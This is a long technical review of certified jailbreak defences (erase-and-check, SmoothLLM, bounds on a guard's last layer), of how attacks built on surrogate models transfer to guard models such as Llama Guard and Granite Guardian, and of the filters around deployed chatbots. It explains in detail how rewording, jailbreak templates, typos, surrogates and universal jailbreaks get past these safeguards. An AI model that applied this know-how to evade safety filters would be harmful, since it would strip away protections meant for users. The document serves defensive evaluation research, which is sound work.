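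These certified figures are the same for every d. A larger d extends the guarantee to longer additions but makes the filter wrongly flag more harmless requests. With d = 20, the Llama 2 version passed 97 percent of 520 harmless requests and the DistilBERT version passed 98 percent of 120.

The guarantee does not cover the 8 percent of harmful requests that Llama 2 misses without any attack. DistilBERT's perfect score is also limited evidence, because missing none of 120 test requests is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5 percent, and the test requests came from the same collection as the training examples.

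Erase-and-check certifies only that harmful requests stay flagged. An attacker can still make a harmless request look harmful, but Kumar and colleagues see little reason for users to do this to their own requests. That seems right when the user writes the whole prompt, but it is less clear when the prompt includes a document from someone else, who might want the system to refuse.

This one-sidedness gives a much stronger guarantee than a majority vote could. If erase-and-check required the filter to flag most versions, an attacker who added more than d/2 tokens could control the majority. With d = 20, a vote could certify at most ten added tokens, and often fewer, because erasing part of the original request may leave a fragment that the filter correctly passes.

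### The cost of checking every remainder

An attacker may also put the extra tokens in the middle of the request. To cover one added block at any position, erase-and-check has to try removing every block of up to d tokens. If the added tokens can be scattered, it has to try removing every combination of up to d tokens. For a prompt of n = 40 tokens, including the added ones, the number of checks is as follows.

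| Position of the added tokens | Growth | Checks at d = 3 | Checks at d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 4 | 21 |
| One block anywhere | nd | 118 | 611 |
| Scattered | nᵈ | 10,701 | about 619 billion |

Kumar and colleagues measured this growth with DistilBERT on harmless prompts that averaged about 14 tokens, though real prompts are often far longer. Covering two scattered tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt on one graphics processor, four took 4.6 seconds and six took 28 seconds.

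False positives also accumulate, since a single wrong flag blocks the request. If each check independently had a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly flagging a harmless text, 21 checks would block about 2 percent of harmless requests and 611 checks would block 46 percent. Actual errors overlap because the remainders resemble each other. DistilBERT still passed 98.3 percent of harmless requests when it had to cover blocks of up to 30 tokens, probably because its training included shortened harmless prompts. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy fell so much faster that Kumar and colleagues stopped at blocks of 12 tokens.

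Removing the end of a request can remove the part that makes it harmless, as when "Explain how burglars pick locks so that I can buy a better one" becomes "Explain how burglars pick locks". The harmless prompts in these tests were mostly general-knowledge questions written by ChatGPT, which probably cause this problem less often than real traffic. Even so, a false-positive rate of 3 percent is thirty times what Cunningham and colleagues allowed their filters on real conversations.

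Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, found a larger drop in performance on 541 harmless instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as writing only in lower case. When erase-and-check filtered the prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of answers that met the requirements fell from 63.2 to 47.2 percent. For Vicuna, a small open model, it fell from 38.1 to 19.3 percent.

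Checking fewer remainders saves time but loses the certified guarantee. When Kumar and colleagues checked a random 30 percent of them, the DistilBERT version still caught over 90 percent of attacked prompts with up to 20 added tokens. Random sampling usually skips the remainder that matches the original request, so it relies on the filter also flagging similar remainders. An attacker who knows about the sampling could try to keep those from being flagged.

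### SmoothLLM and fragile attacks

Many automatically generated attack texts stop working when a few of their characters change. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) therefore makes N copies of a prompt, replaces a random q percent of the characters in each, and has the language model answer every copy. A judge labels each answer as harmful or harmless, and the system returns one of the answers with the majority label.

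The guarantee for SmoothLLM assumes that the added text is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k characters of that text have changed. Let a be the probability that a single noisy copy defeats the attack. The vote then defeats it with probability

Σ (N choose t) aᵗ (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

For Llama 2, the prompts in the study averaged 168 characters, of which 95 were attack text. Replacing 10 percent of a prompt's characters changes 16, about nine of them in the attack text. If changing five attack characters is enough to make the attack fail (k = 5), a single altered copy defeats it about 99 percent of the time, and a vote over ten copies almost never fails. If 12 must change (k = 12), a single copy defeats it only about 9 percent of the time, and the vote stops roughly one attack in a thousand.

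SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on k, the number of character changes needed to make an attack fail, which is a property of the attacker's text. In randomized smoothing for images, the votes at one input limit how much the votes can differ at any nearby input, regardless of who made it. SmoothLLM's operator cannot calculate such a limit from the votes and has to assume that attacks fail when a few characters change. A transferred attack that still works after those changes falls outside the guarantee, even if its text is short.

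In tests, SmoothLLM with enough copies cut the success rate of the type of attack it was designed for from 98 percent on Vicuna and 51 percent on Llama 2 to below 1 percent on both. It only halved the success rates of attacks in fluent language on Vicuna and GPT-4. The noise also lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks. With 20 copies and 5 percent of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent.

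Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. Because an attacker cannot compute gradients through SmoothLLM's character changes, Robey and colleagues built a surrogate of the defence that allows gradients, then transferred the resulting attacks to SmoothLLM. These did no better than attacks made against the undefended model. This is some evidence that SmoothLLM is robust, but a poor surrogate would give the same result.

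Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attack texts really are k-unstable. On Llama 2 and Vicuna, the success rate declined gradually as more characters changed and did not drop to zero at any particular k. They therefore proposed a weaker condition, under which an attack may still succeed with probability at most ε after k or more changes. This gives the bound

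a ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k characters of the attack text change)

In the paper's worked example, an operator accepts ε = 0.05. The paper's fitted curve for one type of attack on Llama 2 falls below that level at k = 6. In a 240-character prompt containing 100 characters of attack text, replacing 24 characters changes at least six characters of the attack text about 98 percent of the time, so a is at least 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93. Ten copies would then defeat the attack more than 99.9 percent of the time, above the example's target of 95 percent.

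This calculation needs ε to hold for each attack text separately, but the fitted curve is an average over many texts. An average success rate of 5 percent could mean that every text works on 5 percent of its noisy copies, in which case the vote stops nearly all of them. Or one text in 20 might work on every copy, and using more copies would not stop it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their fitted curves may not apply beyond the attacks and seven-billion-parameter models they tested.

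Lin and colleagues add a repair step. Their defence changes characters or words at random, rewrites each damaged copy as normal text, for example by paraphrasing or summarising it, and then takes a vote. Their theorem promises a failure rate of at most ε if a single copy leads to a refusal with probability at least

½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

With ten copies and ε = 0.05, that threshold is 0.89. The theorem does not show that the refusal rate stays that high under any particular attack, so the guarantee claimed in the title depends on a condition much like SmoothLLM's.

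The attacks were built on models without the defence and then used on the defended models, which amounts to a transfer test with a very close surrogate. Attacks that add gibberish to the prompt succeeded at most 1 percent of the time against the best version of the defence. One method that produces fluent attacks succeeded 20 percent of the time on Vicuna and 12 percent on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and these rates rose only to 22 and 16 percent when the attacker adapted to the defence. A stronger method reached 38 percent on Vicuna and 31 percent on GPT-3.5 Turbo without adapting.

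Conversations weaken such guarantees further, because an attacker gets a new chance with every message. If each turn stays safe with a guaranteed probability of 95 percent, the guarantee for ten turns is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to improve on this in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. One of their bounds replaces the 95 percent with the probability that a turn both stays safe and keeps most of its safety margin. This cannot raise the guarantee, because meeting both conditions is never more likely than meeting the first alone. They also state that their formal guarantee covers only bounded edits, such as a few changed characters, and not attacks that work through meaning.

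### Verifying the last layer of a guard model

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, avoid measuring distances between texts by working with a classifier's internal activations. A typical guard classifier turns a text into a list of numbers x, and its last layer computes

z = w · x + b

where w is a list of weights and b a constant. A sigmoid function σ then converts z into a score between 0 and 1. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar activations, so Kezins and colleagues collected the activations of known harmful texts and drew a box around them. The box allows each number xᵢ to range from a lower limit lᵢ to an upper limit uᵢ.

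The lowest value of z in the box is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

Each term depends on only one of the numbers, so choosing the worse limit for each number separately gives the worst point in the box. The sigmoid increases with z, so if σ(z_min) exceeds the threshold, the classifier flags every point in it. The calculation is exact and takes a single pass through the weights.

For example, let w = (2, −1) and b = −1, and suppose two known harmful texts have the activations (1, 0) and (3, 2). Their z values are 1 and 3 and their scores are 0.73 and 0.95, so a threshold of 0.5 catches both. In the box around them, the first number ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 2. Its worst point is (1, 2), where z_min = 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 and the score is 0.27, so the box fails. If the second number went no higher than 0.5, z_min would be 0.5, the lowest score would be 0.62 and the box would pass.

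No known text has the activations (1, 2) in this example, and perhaps no text does. Failing points in real classifiers may also match no text, since their activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers and their boxes are mostly empty space. Kezins and colleagues cannot convert a failing point back into text.

They trained three toxic-language classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and built the boxes from 10,000 toxic exchanges. They rotated the boxes to fit the data closely, and also tried clustering the data and using a smaller box for each cluster. Every configuration failed for all three classifiers.

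The single boxes had to fail because they included texts that the classifiers miss. Some of the exchanges used to build them scored far below the thresholds. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, compared with thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. These misses are real errors, but they occurred without any attack, and running the classifiers on the same exchanges would have revealed them.

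Kezins and colleagues also fitted Gaussian distributions to the harmful activations and calculated how much of each distribution lies above the threshold. This coverage was 90 percent for GPT-2, 80 percent for Llama and 55 percent for BERT. Lowering the threshold raised BERT's coverage to 100 percent but reduced its accuracy on 200 test exchanges from 90 to 70.5 percent, because it flagged many more harmless ones.

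Higher coverage did not mean higher accuracy. GPT-2's classifier had higher coverage than Llama's but was only 80 percent accurate on the test exchanges, compared with 98.5 percent for Llama's. Part of the difference in coverage may come from the fitted distributions, since the one for Llama had to leave out correlations between the activations.

A box that passed would not have certified robustness to transferred attacks either. The proof covers only the last layer, but an attacker changes the text, which the rest of the network turns into activations. An altered request's activations could therefore fall outside the box. To rule this out, researchers would need to prove where the activations for every permitted alteration fall, which requires a perturbation set for text and usable bounds for the whole network.

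### Requests that fall outside the guarantees

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six defences on harmful requests in fluent language, where the intent is spread over the whole text, so there is no separate addition to remove. They ran 100 such prompts, most from more than 40 public sources, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The audit produced 13,800 records, including those from different settings and a separate test of conversations. A guard model labelled the answers as harmful or not, and three people checked a subset of the labels.

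The attacks succeeded on average 13.33 percent of the time without a defence, 15.17 percent with SmoothLLM, and 13.16 percent with erase-and-check, whether it erased up to 10, 30 or 50 percent of the tokens. The best of the other single-prompt defences reduced the average to 10.66 percent. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts even without a defence, so the averages mostly reflect the other two, Phi-4 and Granite 4.1.

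SmoothLLM raised the attack success rate on Phi-4 from 24 to 38 percent. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random characters disturb the wording that the model has learned to refuse. The voting rule could also contribute, because it amplifies the model's most common response. If a model refuses each noisy copy of a request 30 percent of the time, a vote over ten copies produces a refusal only about 15 percent of the time. The increase could also be partly due to chance, since the audit made 30 such comparisons without correcting for their number.

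The erase-and-check results need more caution because the audit's implementation may differ from the original. A filter that only blocks requests cannot make a model answer something it would otherwise refuse, yet the success rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0 to 11 percent. The audit also counts 91 successful attacks among records in which every shortened version was unsafe, although the original procedure blocks a prompt if the filter flags any version. The exact rates are therefore less informative than the lack of any improvement with deeper erasure.

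That lack of improvement is expected, given the theorem's conditions. Erase-and-check is guaranteed to flag a prompt if one of its erasures leaves a request that the filter flags on its own. When an attacker rewords the whole request, erasing tokens from the end shortens the new wording but never restores the old one. Similarly, SmoothLLM's guarantee does not apply because a few wrong characters rarely change the meaning of a fluent request.

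The audit did not test adaptive attacks or attacks transferred from a surrogate model. Most of its prompts were already public, none were optimised for these models or defences, and the assumed attacker did not know which defence was in place. Some developers may have trained their models to resist similar prompts, so new wordings could succeed more often.

None of these results contradicts the theorems. A counterexample to erase-and-check would be a request that the filter reliably flags on its own but lets through once someone adds at most d tokens to the end. The proof rules this out if the code works correctly. Rewordings get past the filter by changing the request itself, which the proof doesn't cover. An operator who quotes the 92 percent therefore has to add that it applies to harmful requests in their original wording, with at most d tokens after them.

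## Measured transfer to published guard models

Certificates for text filters don't cover most paraphrases, so only tests can show whether a filter still catches a reworded request. Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba have all published guard models that anyone can download and test. Researchers have run many such tests, but few measured transfer from a surrogate, and those few found transfer rates from under 1 percent to over 80 percent.

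### How a guard model reaches a verdict

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained its first guard model. Meta took opening prompts from a public collection of conversations released by Anthropic and had a Llama model write both cooperative answers and refusals. Its own testers then labelled each prompt and each answer as safe or as belonging to one of six categories of harm. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs, of which 3,915 had prompts about criminal planning and only 89 had prompts about self-harm. Meta used three-quarters of the pairs to further train Llama 2 7B, a general language model, and kept the rest as a test set.

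The finished guard reads a text with four parts: a list of harm categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, the conversation, and the required format of the verdict. It then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, names the violated categories. In some training examples, Inan and colleagues removed the violated categories from the list and changed the label to "safe", to teach the model to apply only the listed categories. An operator can therefore change the policy by editing the list.

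The score comes from the first token of the verdict. In its model card for Llama Guard 2, a 2024 successor with eight billion parameters and 11 categories, Meta uses the probability of "unsafe" as the score and a threshold of 0.5. Let a and b be the model's raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe". If no other token has a noticeable probability,

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

A margin a − b of 3 gives a score of 0.95. An attack that lowers the margin by 4 reduces the score to 0.27, so the input passes at a threshold of 0.5 but is still flagged at 0.2. Later versions work in much the same way. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page lists 14 categories and the same scoring method, and NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* describes a version that also accepts images.

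A guard model does best on tests that use the definition of harm it was trained on. Meta compared its first two guards on a test set with the 11 new categories. Llama Guard 2 had an F1 score of 0.915, and the original Llama Guard, trained on six categories, had 0.665. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct.

### Optimised, reused and newly written inputs

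*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) defines a transfer-only test as one in which the attacker may not adapt a transferred attack to its target. Only inputs optimised on a surrogate and used unchanged qualify.

Many tests of guard models reuse known prompts instead, such as jailbreak texts from internet forums. These texts may once have worked on a chatbot, but their writers were not trying to lower a guard's score, and developers may have trained the guard on them. Other tests use newly written prompts, which are unlikely to be in the guard's training data. These tests measure how well the guard generalises, without using a surrogate.

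*On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) reports that a single added token deceives guard models 44.5 percent of the time on average. The researchers attacked each of the 15 models directly, so this is a white-box result rather than a measure of transfer. The figure also includes harmful requests that the models missed without any attack, which averaged 7.1 percent.

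### Llama Guard 2 and four small surrogates

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, ran a test that does meet the definition. Their surrogates were the language models BERT (110 million parameters) and RoBERTa (125 million). They trained one copy of each to recognise toxic comments in Jigsaw, a collection of Wikipedia comments, and another on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. With full access to these four classifiers, they attacked 7,400 texts for each one and succeeded on 33 to 69 percent. They then gave the successful texts to Llama Guard 2.

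An attack counted as transferred if Llama Guard 2 had labelled the original text correctly and mislabelled the altered one.

| Surrogate and its training data | Transfer rate, all texts | Transfer rate, toxic texts only | Llama Guard 2 accuracy, original texts | Llama Guard 2 accuracy, altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 3.1% | 26.3% | 90.5% | 88.3% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 1.8% | 18.9% | 90.5% | 90.0% |
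| BERT, ToxiGen | 14.6% | 42.2% | 68.5% | 60.6% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 8.3% | 30.8% | 68.5% | 63.6% |

The low Jigsaw rates are weak evidence of robustness, because a filter that never flags anything would appear even more robust. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw comments were toxic, so such a filter would be 92.1 percent accurate on the originals, and no attack could change its output. Llama Guard 2 came close to this, catching only about 6.5 percent of the toxic comments, or roughly 38 of the 583.

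Many of those misses were correct under Llama Guard 2's own policy. Jigsaw labels rude and insulting comments as toxic, whereas Llama Guard 2's hate category covers text that demeans people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability. A comment that calls another editor an idiot is therefore toxic under Jigsaw's definition but safe under Llama Guard 2's. ToxiGen's statements about minorities fit the hate category much better, so an attack on them had more correct verdicts to overturn.

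Testers can reduce such a mismatch by writing the dataset's definition of harm into the guard's list of categories. Inan and colleagues did this with the first Llama Guard and a dataset from OpenAI, and the guard's results improved slightly.

The overall transfer rates also combine harmless texts that the guard began to flag with toxic texts that it began to miss. The rates on toxic texts matter more to an operator worried about evasion, and on ToxiGen these were 31 and 42 percent. Furniturewala and Zubiaga call the transfer "negligible" in their main text but "partial but non-trivial" in the appendix, and the second description fits the ToxiGen results better.

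The paper leaves the denominator of these rates unclear. It defines the transfer rate as a fraction of all the texts that had fooled the surrogate. But Llama Guard 2 caught only 6.5 percent of toxic Jigsaw comments before the attack, so an attack could hardly change its label from toxic to safe on 26.3 percent of them. The toxic rates are probably fractions of the texts that it had labelled correctly, in which case the two Jigsaw figures are based on a few dozen comments at most.

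Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that transfer depends on the dataset, not the surrogate's architecture. The dataset clearly had the larger effect, but on ToxiGen the BERT surrogate's transfer rate was nearly twice RoBERTa's.

They also attacked Llama Guard 2 directly, with full access, and succeeded on 1,609 of 2,000 ToxiGen statements, or 80 percent. That count almost certainly includes statements the guard had already mislabelled before the attack, because its measured accuracy of 69 percent implies only about 1,380 correct labels on the originals. If the count includes all of those mistakes, the attack overturned about 72 percent of the correct verdicts, which is still several times the overall transfer rates.

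### Closer surrogates and altered images

BERT and RoBERTa are poor substitutes for a guard about 70 times their size, and a real attacker could choose a model more closely related to it. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) built inputs using Llama 3.1 8B, the public model from which Meta made Llama Guard 3. These inputs passed four guard classifiers about 82 percent of the time on average.

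Transfer can also be close to zero. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) altered harmless pictures to try to make guards that check images together with text block them. An attacker could post such pictures online, and a chatbot would then refuse people who used them in a request. The altered pictures succeeded 75.6 to 85.9 percent of the time on the guard they were built for, but 0.7 to 3.7 percent on other guards.

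This attack relied on how one guard represents images internally. Gupta and colleagues found that changes aimed at one model's representations rarely affect another model, which plausibly explains the low transfer rates. These rates concern false alarms, so they do not establish that harmful images would transfer equally badly.

### Known jailbreaks

Bassani and Sanchez tested 13 guard models and two versions of Mistral 7B, a general model they instructed to act as a guard. They used 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The models missed 0 to 28 percent of the harmful requests in their original wording.

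They then placed each of the 100 requests inside 84 published jailbreak templates. Llama Guard 3 8B, by far the most downloaded guard at the time, missed 1 percent of the original requests and 10 percent of the templated ones. It and eight other models missed every request in at least one template. An attacker who tried one template at random would therefore get past Llama Guard 10 percent of the time, but one who tried all 84 would get every request past it.

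IBM's four Granite Guardian models and an academic guard called MD-Judge did much better, missing at most 8 percent of harmful requests even with the most effective template. But they may have flagged the templates rather than the requests inside them. When Bassani and Sanchez put harmless requests into the same templates, MD-Judge flagged 89 percent of them and the Granite Guardian models flagged between 22 and 85 percent. Some templates may be harmful in themselves, which would justify some of these flags.

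Bassani and Sanchez also rewrote the harmful requests by hand in indirect language. The models missed between 3 and 51 percent of these versions, and Llama Guard 3 8B missed 32 percent. With only 100 requests, each figure is uncertain by up to about ten percentage points. The researchers warn against treating a good result as proof of robustness, because their requests were unusually easy to recognise as harmful.

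### Newly written prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones, many of which framed a request as research or business. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0 percent, but fell to 33.8 percent on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, from 56.2 to 49.7 percent.

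Part of the difference in scores between the two sets comes from their mix of harmful and harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones. A guard that rarely flags anything therefore scores much better on the public set, even if it is equally bad at spotting harmful prompts in both. The last two columns give estimates that roughly correct for this, using Young's totals and assuming that each guard did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts in general.

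| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 91% | about 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 85% | about 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 83% | about 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | about 59% | about 50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | about 49% |
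| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | about 19% |

The correction leaves Qwen3Guard's 57-point fall intact but shrinks Llama Guard 3 8B's from 26 points to 6.5. Llama Guard caught few harmful prompts in either set. Young puts the margin of error for the new prompts at 8.2 points, so Llama Guard's remaining fall could be chance, but Qwen3Guard's is far too large to be.

Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise to new prompts, and suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B may suit operators who expect new attacks. But a small gap between the catch rates on the two prompt sets is a poor criterion by itself. This guard caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and got about a third of the harmless ones wrong. Flipping a coin would also catch half of each set, with no gap. Operators would learn more from the share of new harmful prompts caught at a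 stated false-positive rate.

Young wrote the study's new prompts and acknowledges that they may favour styles expected to succeed. Some labels are also debatable. One published example is a general question about protection against social engineering, which a guard could reasonably classify as safe.

### Contaminated test data

A guard may score well on public prompts because its developers trained it on them, sometimes by accident. Meta found that Llama Guard 2's training data overlapped with the test portion of BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, because both drew on the same Anthropic conversations. Meta made new splits to keep the training and test data separate.

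Young suggests that contamination may explain the falls in accuracy but says the study can't prove it. The new prompts also differ in style and may be harder. To separate these explanations, a test has to change the wording of a known prompt while keeping everything else as similar as possible.

Bassani and Sanchez reworded one published template but kept its logic. With the original wording, four Granite Guardian models missed at most 2 percent of harmful requests, counting a request as missed if any of five versions of the template got it through. With the new wording, they missed between 29 and 98 percent. Three of the four had also flagged more than 90 percent of harmless requests in every version of the original, which is further evidence that they had learned to recognise its wording.

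The rewording may also have made the template stronger. Miss rates rose for 14 of the 15 models, including several that had done badly against the original and so had probably not been trained on it. The first Llama Guard's miss rate, for example, rose from 80 to 100 percent. Contamination explains the Granite Guardian results well but may not account for the whole increase.

More recent work suggests that the effect varies widely. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that the detector protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data but scored zero on 200 unseen prompts, catching none of the harmful ones. The paper attributes this to memorisation, but the unseen set consists of harmful and harmless requests, and a detector trained to spot attempts to override a model's instructions might ignore a plainly worded harmful request.

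*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) found a much smaller effect in its own guard. The guard caught 80.6 percent of the attacks in a public test set. One category, about a tenth of the set, had leaked into the guard's training data, and the guard caught 99.6 percent of the attacks in it. Without that category, the overall figure fell only to 78.4 percent. The guard also caught 99.9 percent of the attacks in a Russian test set that it had partly seen, and the paper advises against treating that result as an independent estimate.

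The safest remedy is to use test data that none of the guards could have been trained on. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) drew its main test sets from a live service's traffic and kept them separate from its own training data. Such prompts also resemble what the service receives more closely than prompts written by researchers do. Once published, though, they can end up in the training data of later guards.

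### What a transfer test should report

Suppose a guard flags 700 of 1,000 harmful requests. Testers then use a surrogate model to alter all 1,000, and the guard misses 280 of the 700 it had caught. The transfer rate is 40 percent if measured against the requests caught before the attack, or 28 percent if measured against all requests. If the guard still misses the other 300, its total miss rate is 58 percent. Readers can't tell how much the attack contributed unless the testers report the miss rate before the attack and say which denominator they used.

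Bassani and Sanchez found that one ordinary, unoptimised typo per keyword raised Llama Guard 2's miss rate from 8 percent to between 17 and 33 percent, depending on the type of typo. Some of the transfer that Furniturewala and Zubiaga measured may therefore reflect a general difficulty with altered text rather than a weakness shared with BERT or RoBERTa. Testers could check this by using equally large random changes to the same texts as another baseline.

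The surrogate also needs a full description that covers its size, training data, relation to the target, and the attack's success rate on it. A low transfer rate from a small, unrelated classifier is weak evidence of robustness if the target is a modified version of a public model that attackers can download. Testing several surrogates, including the target's base model, would give a better estimate of the risk.

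Testers should also state their scoring rule, including the threshold, the number of attempts per request and how they treat unclear answers. In Young's test, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B caught 49.9 percent of harmful prompts and let 12.5 percent through. The remaining 38 percent or so presumably drew answers that Young's software could not read as a verdict. An operator who blocks requests with unreadable verdicts would get far more protection from this guard than one who lets them through, but also more false alarms.

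People need to check whether the altered requests are still harmful. Replacing a word can turn an insult into a neutral remark, and a guard that then labels it safe is correct. If reviewers found that 70 of the 280 newly missed requests were no longer harmful, 210 of the original 700 would be real evasions, and the transfer rate would be 30 percent instead of 40.

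## Transfer and the filters of deployed language models

The filters around Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are harder to study than published guard models, which anyone can download and test for errors. The companies that run these filters keep the weights private, combine the filters with the model's own refusals, update them when they choose, and can suspend the accounts of people who attack them. These protections work best against attackers who have to experiment on the live system, and less well against those who can do most of their experimenting on a good surrogate.

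### Private weights and related models

Keeping a filter's weights private prevents outsiders from computing its gradients. This secrecy is compatible with Kerckhoffs' principle because the operator can replace the weights after a leak. But attackers can still use a surrogate. Developers usually make a filter by further training an existing language model, and if that model is public, attackers can download it as a closely related surrogate, as Nahin and colleagues did with the base model of Llama Guard 3.

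Anthropic builds its filters from Claude models, whose weights it has not published, so attackers cannot use those models as surrogates. Less closely related models may still be useful. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) attacked a research pipeline of filters around a language model. They had no access to the pipeline while building the attacks, which succeeded 33 percent of the time.

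In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), the same team advise developers to keep production filters strictly separate from publicly available models. They also recommend giving every refusal the same format and response time, so that users can't tell which layer blocked a request, and testing the layers together against attacks designed for the whole system.

### Constitutional Classifiers under direct attack

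Anthropic has published more about its filters, the Constitutional Classifiers, than other developers have about theirs. Sharma and colleagues begin with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution. They use a language model to generate example requests and answers for each entry, then train the filters on these examples and on reworded and translated versions.

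The 2025 paper reports tests of two versions. In the first test, 183 active participants in a bounty programme attacked a prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They sought a universal jailbreak, a single approach that draws detailed answers to most questions in a field. No approach in their 113 reports drew answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

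Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller filters that covered only chemical weapons. This version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. It raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which is too few to rule out chance. Software assembled the attack prompts in this test largely from known methods, so the 4.4 percent figure does not show how well the filters would withstand people who study them.

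Anthropic reports that in a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version of its filters that covered chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out some other way. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas it could update a commercial system.

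The 2026 system starts with a linear probe, a tiny classifier that reuses numbers the guarded model has already computed. For each token, the probe computes a weighted sum of Claude's internal activations, as the last layer of a typical guard classifier does. The system averages this value over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token cannot stop an answer. If the average is high enough, the exchange goes to a separate filter made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final value combines both verdicts:

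z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(filter)

If the probe gives 2 and the filter gives −1, the result is 0.65. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would block the exchange even though the filter alone would have passed it.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a public model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate filter with 4 billion parameters. They compared four designs by counting serious breaks, meaning attacks that worked on more than five of eight questions.

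| Design | Serious breaks | Live traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and filter together | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% | 3.5 |

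The savings are large, as Anthropic estimates that the final design adds roughly 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Refusals fell less than the usual comparison suggests. Anthropic compares the final design's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper, but its own later implementation of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. If serious breaks had occurred at the first design's rate, testers would have found between three and four on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Bounty participants found no fully universal jailbreak for the third design either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort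 and automated tools.

In all of these human tests, participants attacked the filters directly and got feedback from the target. They could also have brought attacks built on other models, but the published results do not include a separate count of those. Breaks per query is a poor measure of the risk from transfer, because most of the 198,000 queries were trial and error. With a perfect surrogate, an attacker could make those attempts on their own computer and send the target only the one that worked.

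The probe may make a good surrogate harder to find, because it reads Claude's private activations, and attacks on representations rarely transfer between independently developed models. But an attacker who sends text to Claude changes the input, and Gupta and colleagues found that input changes can transfer. Anthropic argues that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than a model's output, but it has not published a test of whether attacks transfer to the probe.

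### Attacks built on earlier models

OpenAI combines its models' refusals with filters and searches for abuse afterwards. Its filters for GPT-5.6 included classifiers that, like Anthropic's probe, use the model's activations. The jailbreak tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card leave out the production filters, but one test comes close to a transfer test. According to OpenAI, attacker models produced a fixed set of prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which served as surrogates, and testers then gave the prompts to Astra. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had not helped generate Astra's training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had learned to recognise that attacker's style.

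OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6. When the prompts come from attacks on older models, some of such a gap results from the test design, because the attacks were made for the older models and only transferred to the new one. The system card says that lower scores for the older models are expected.

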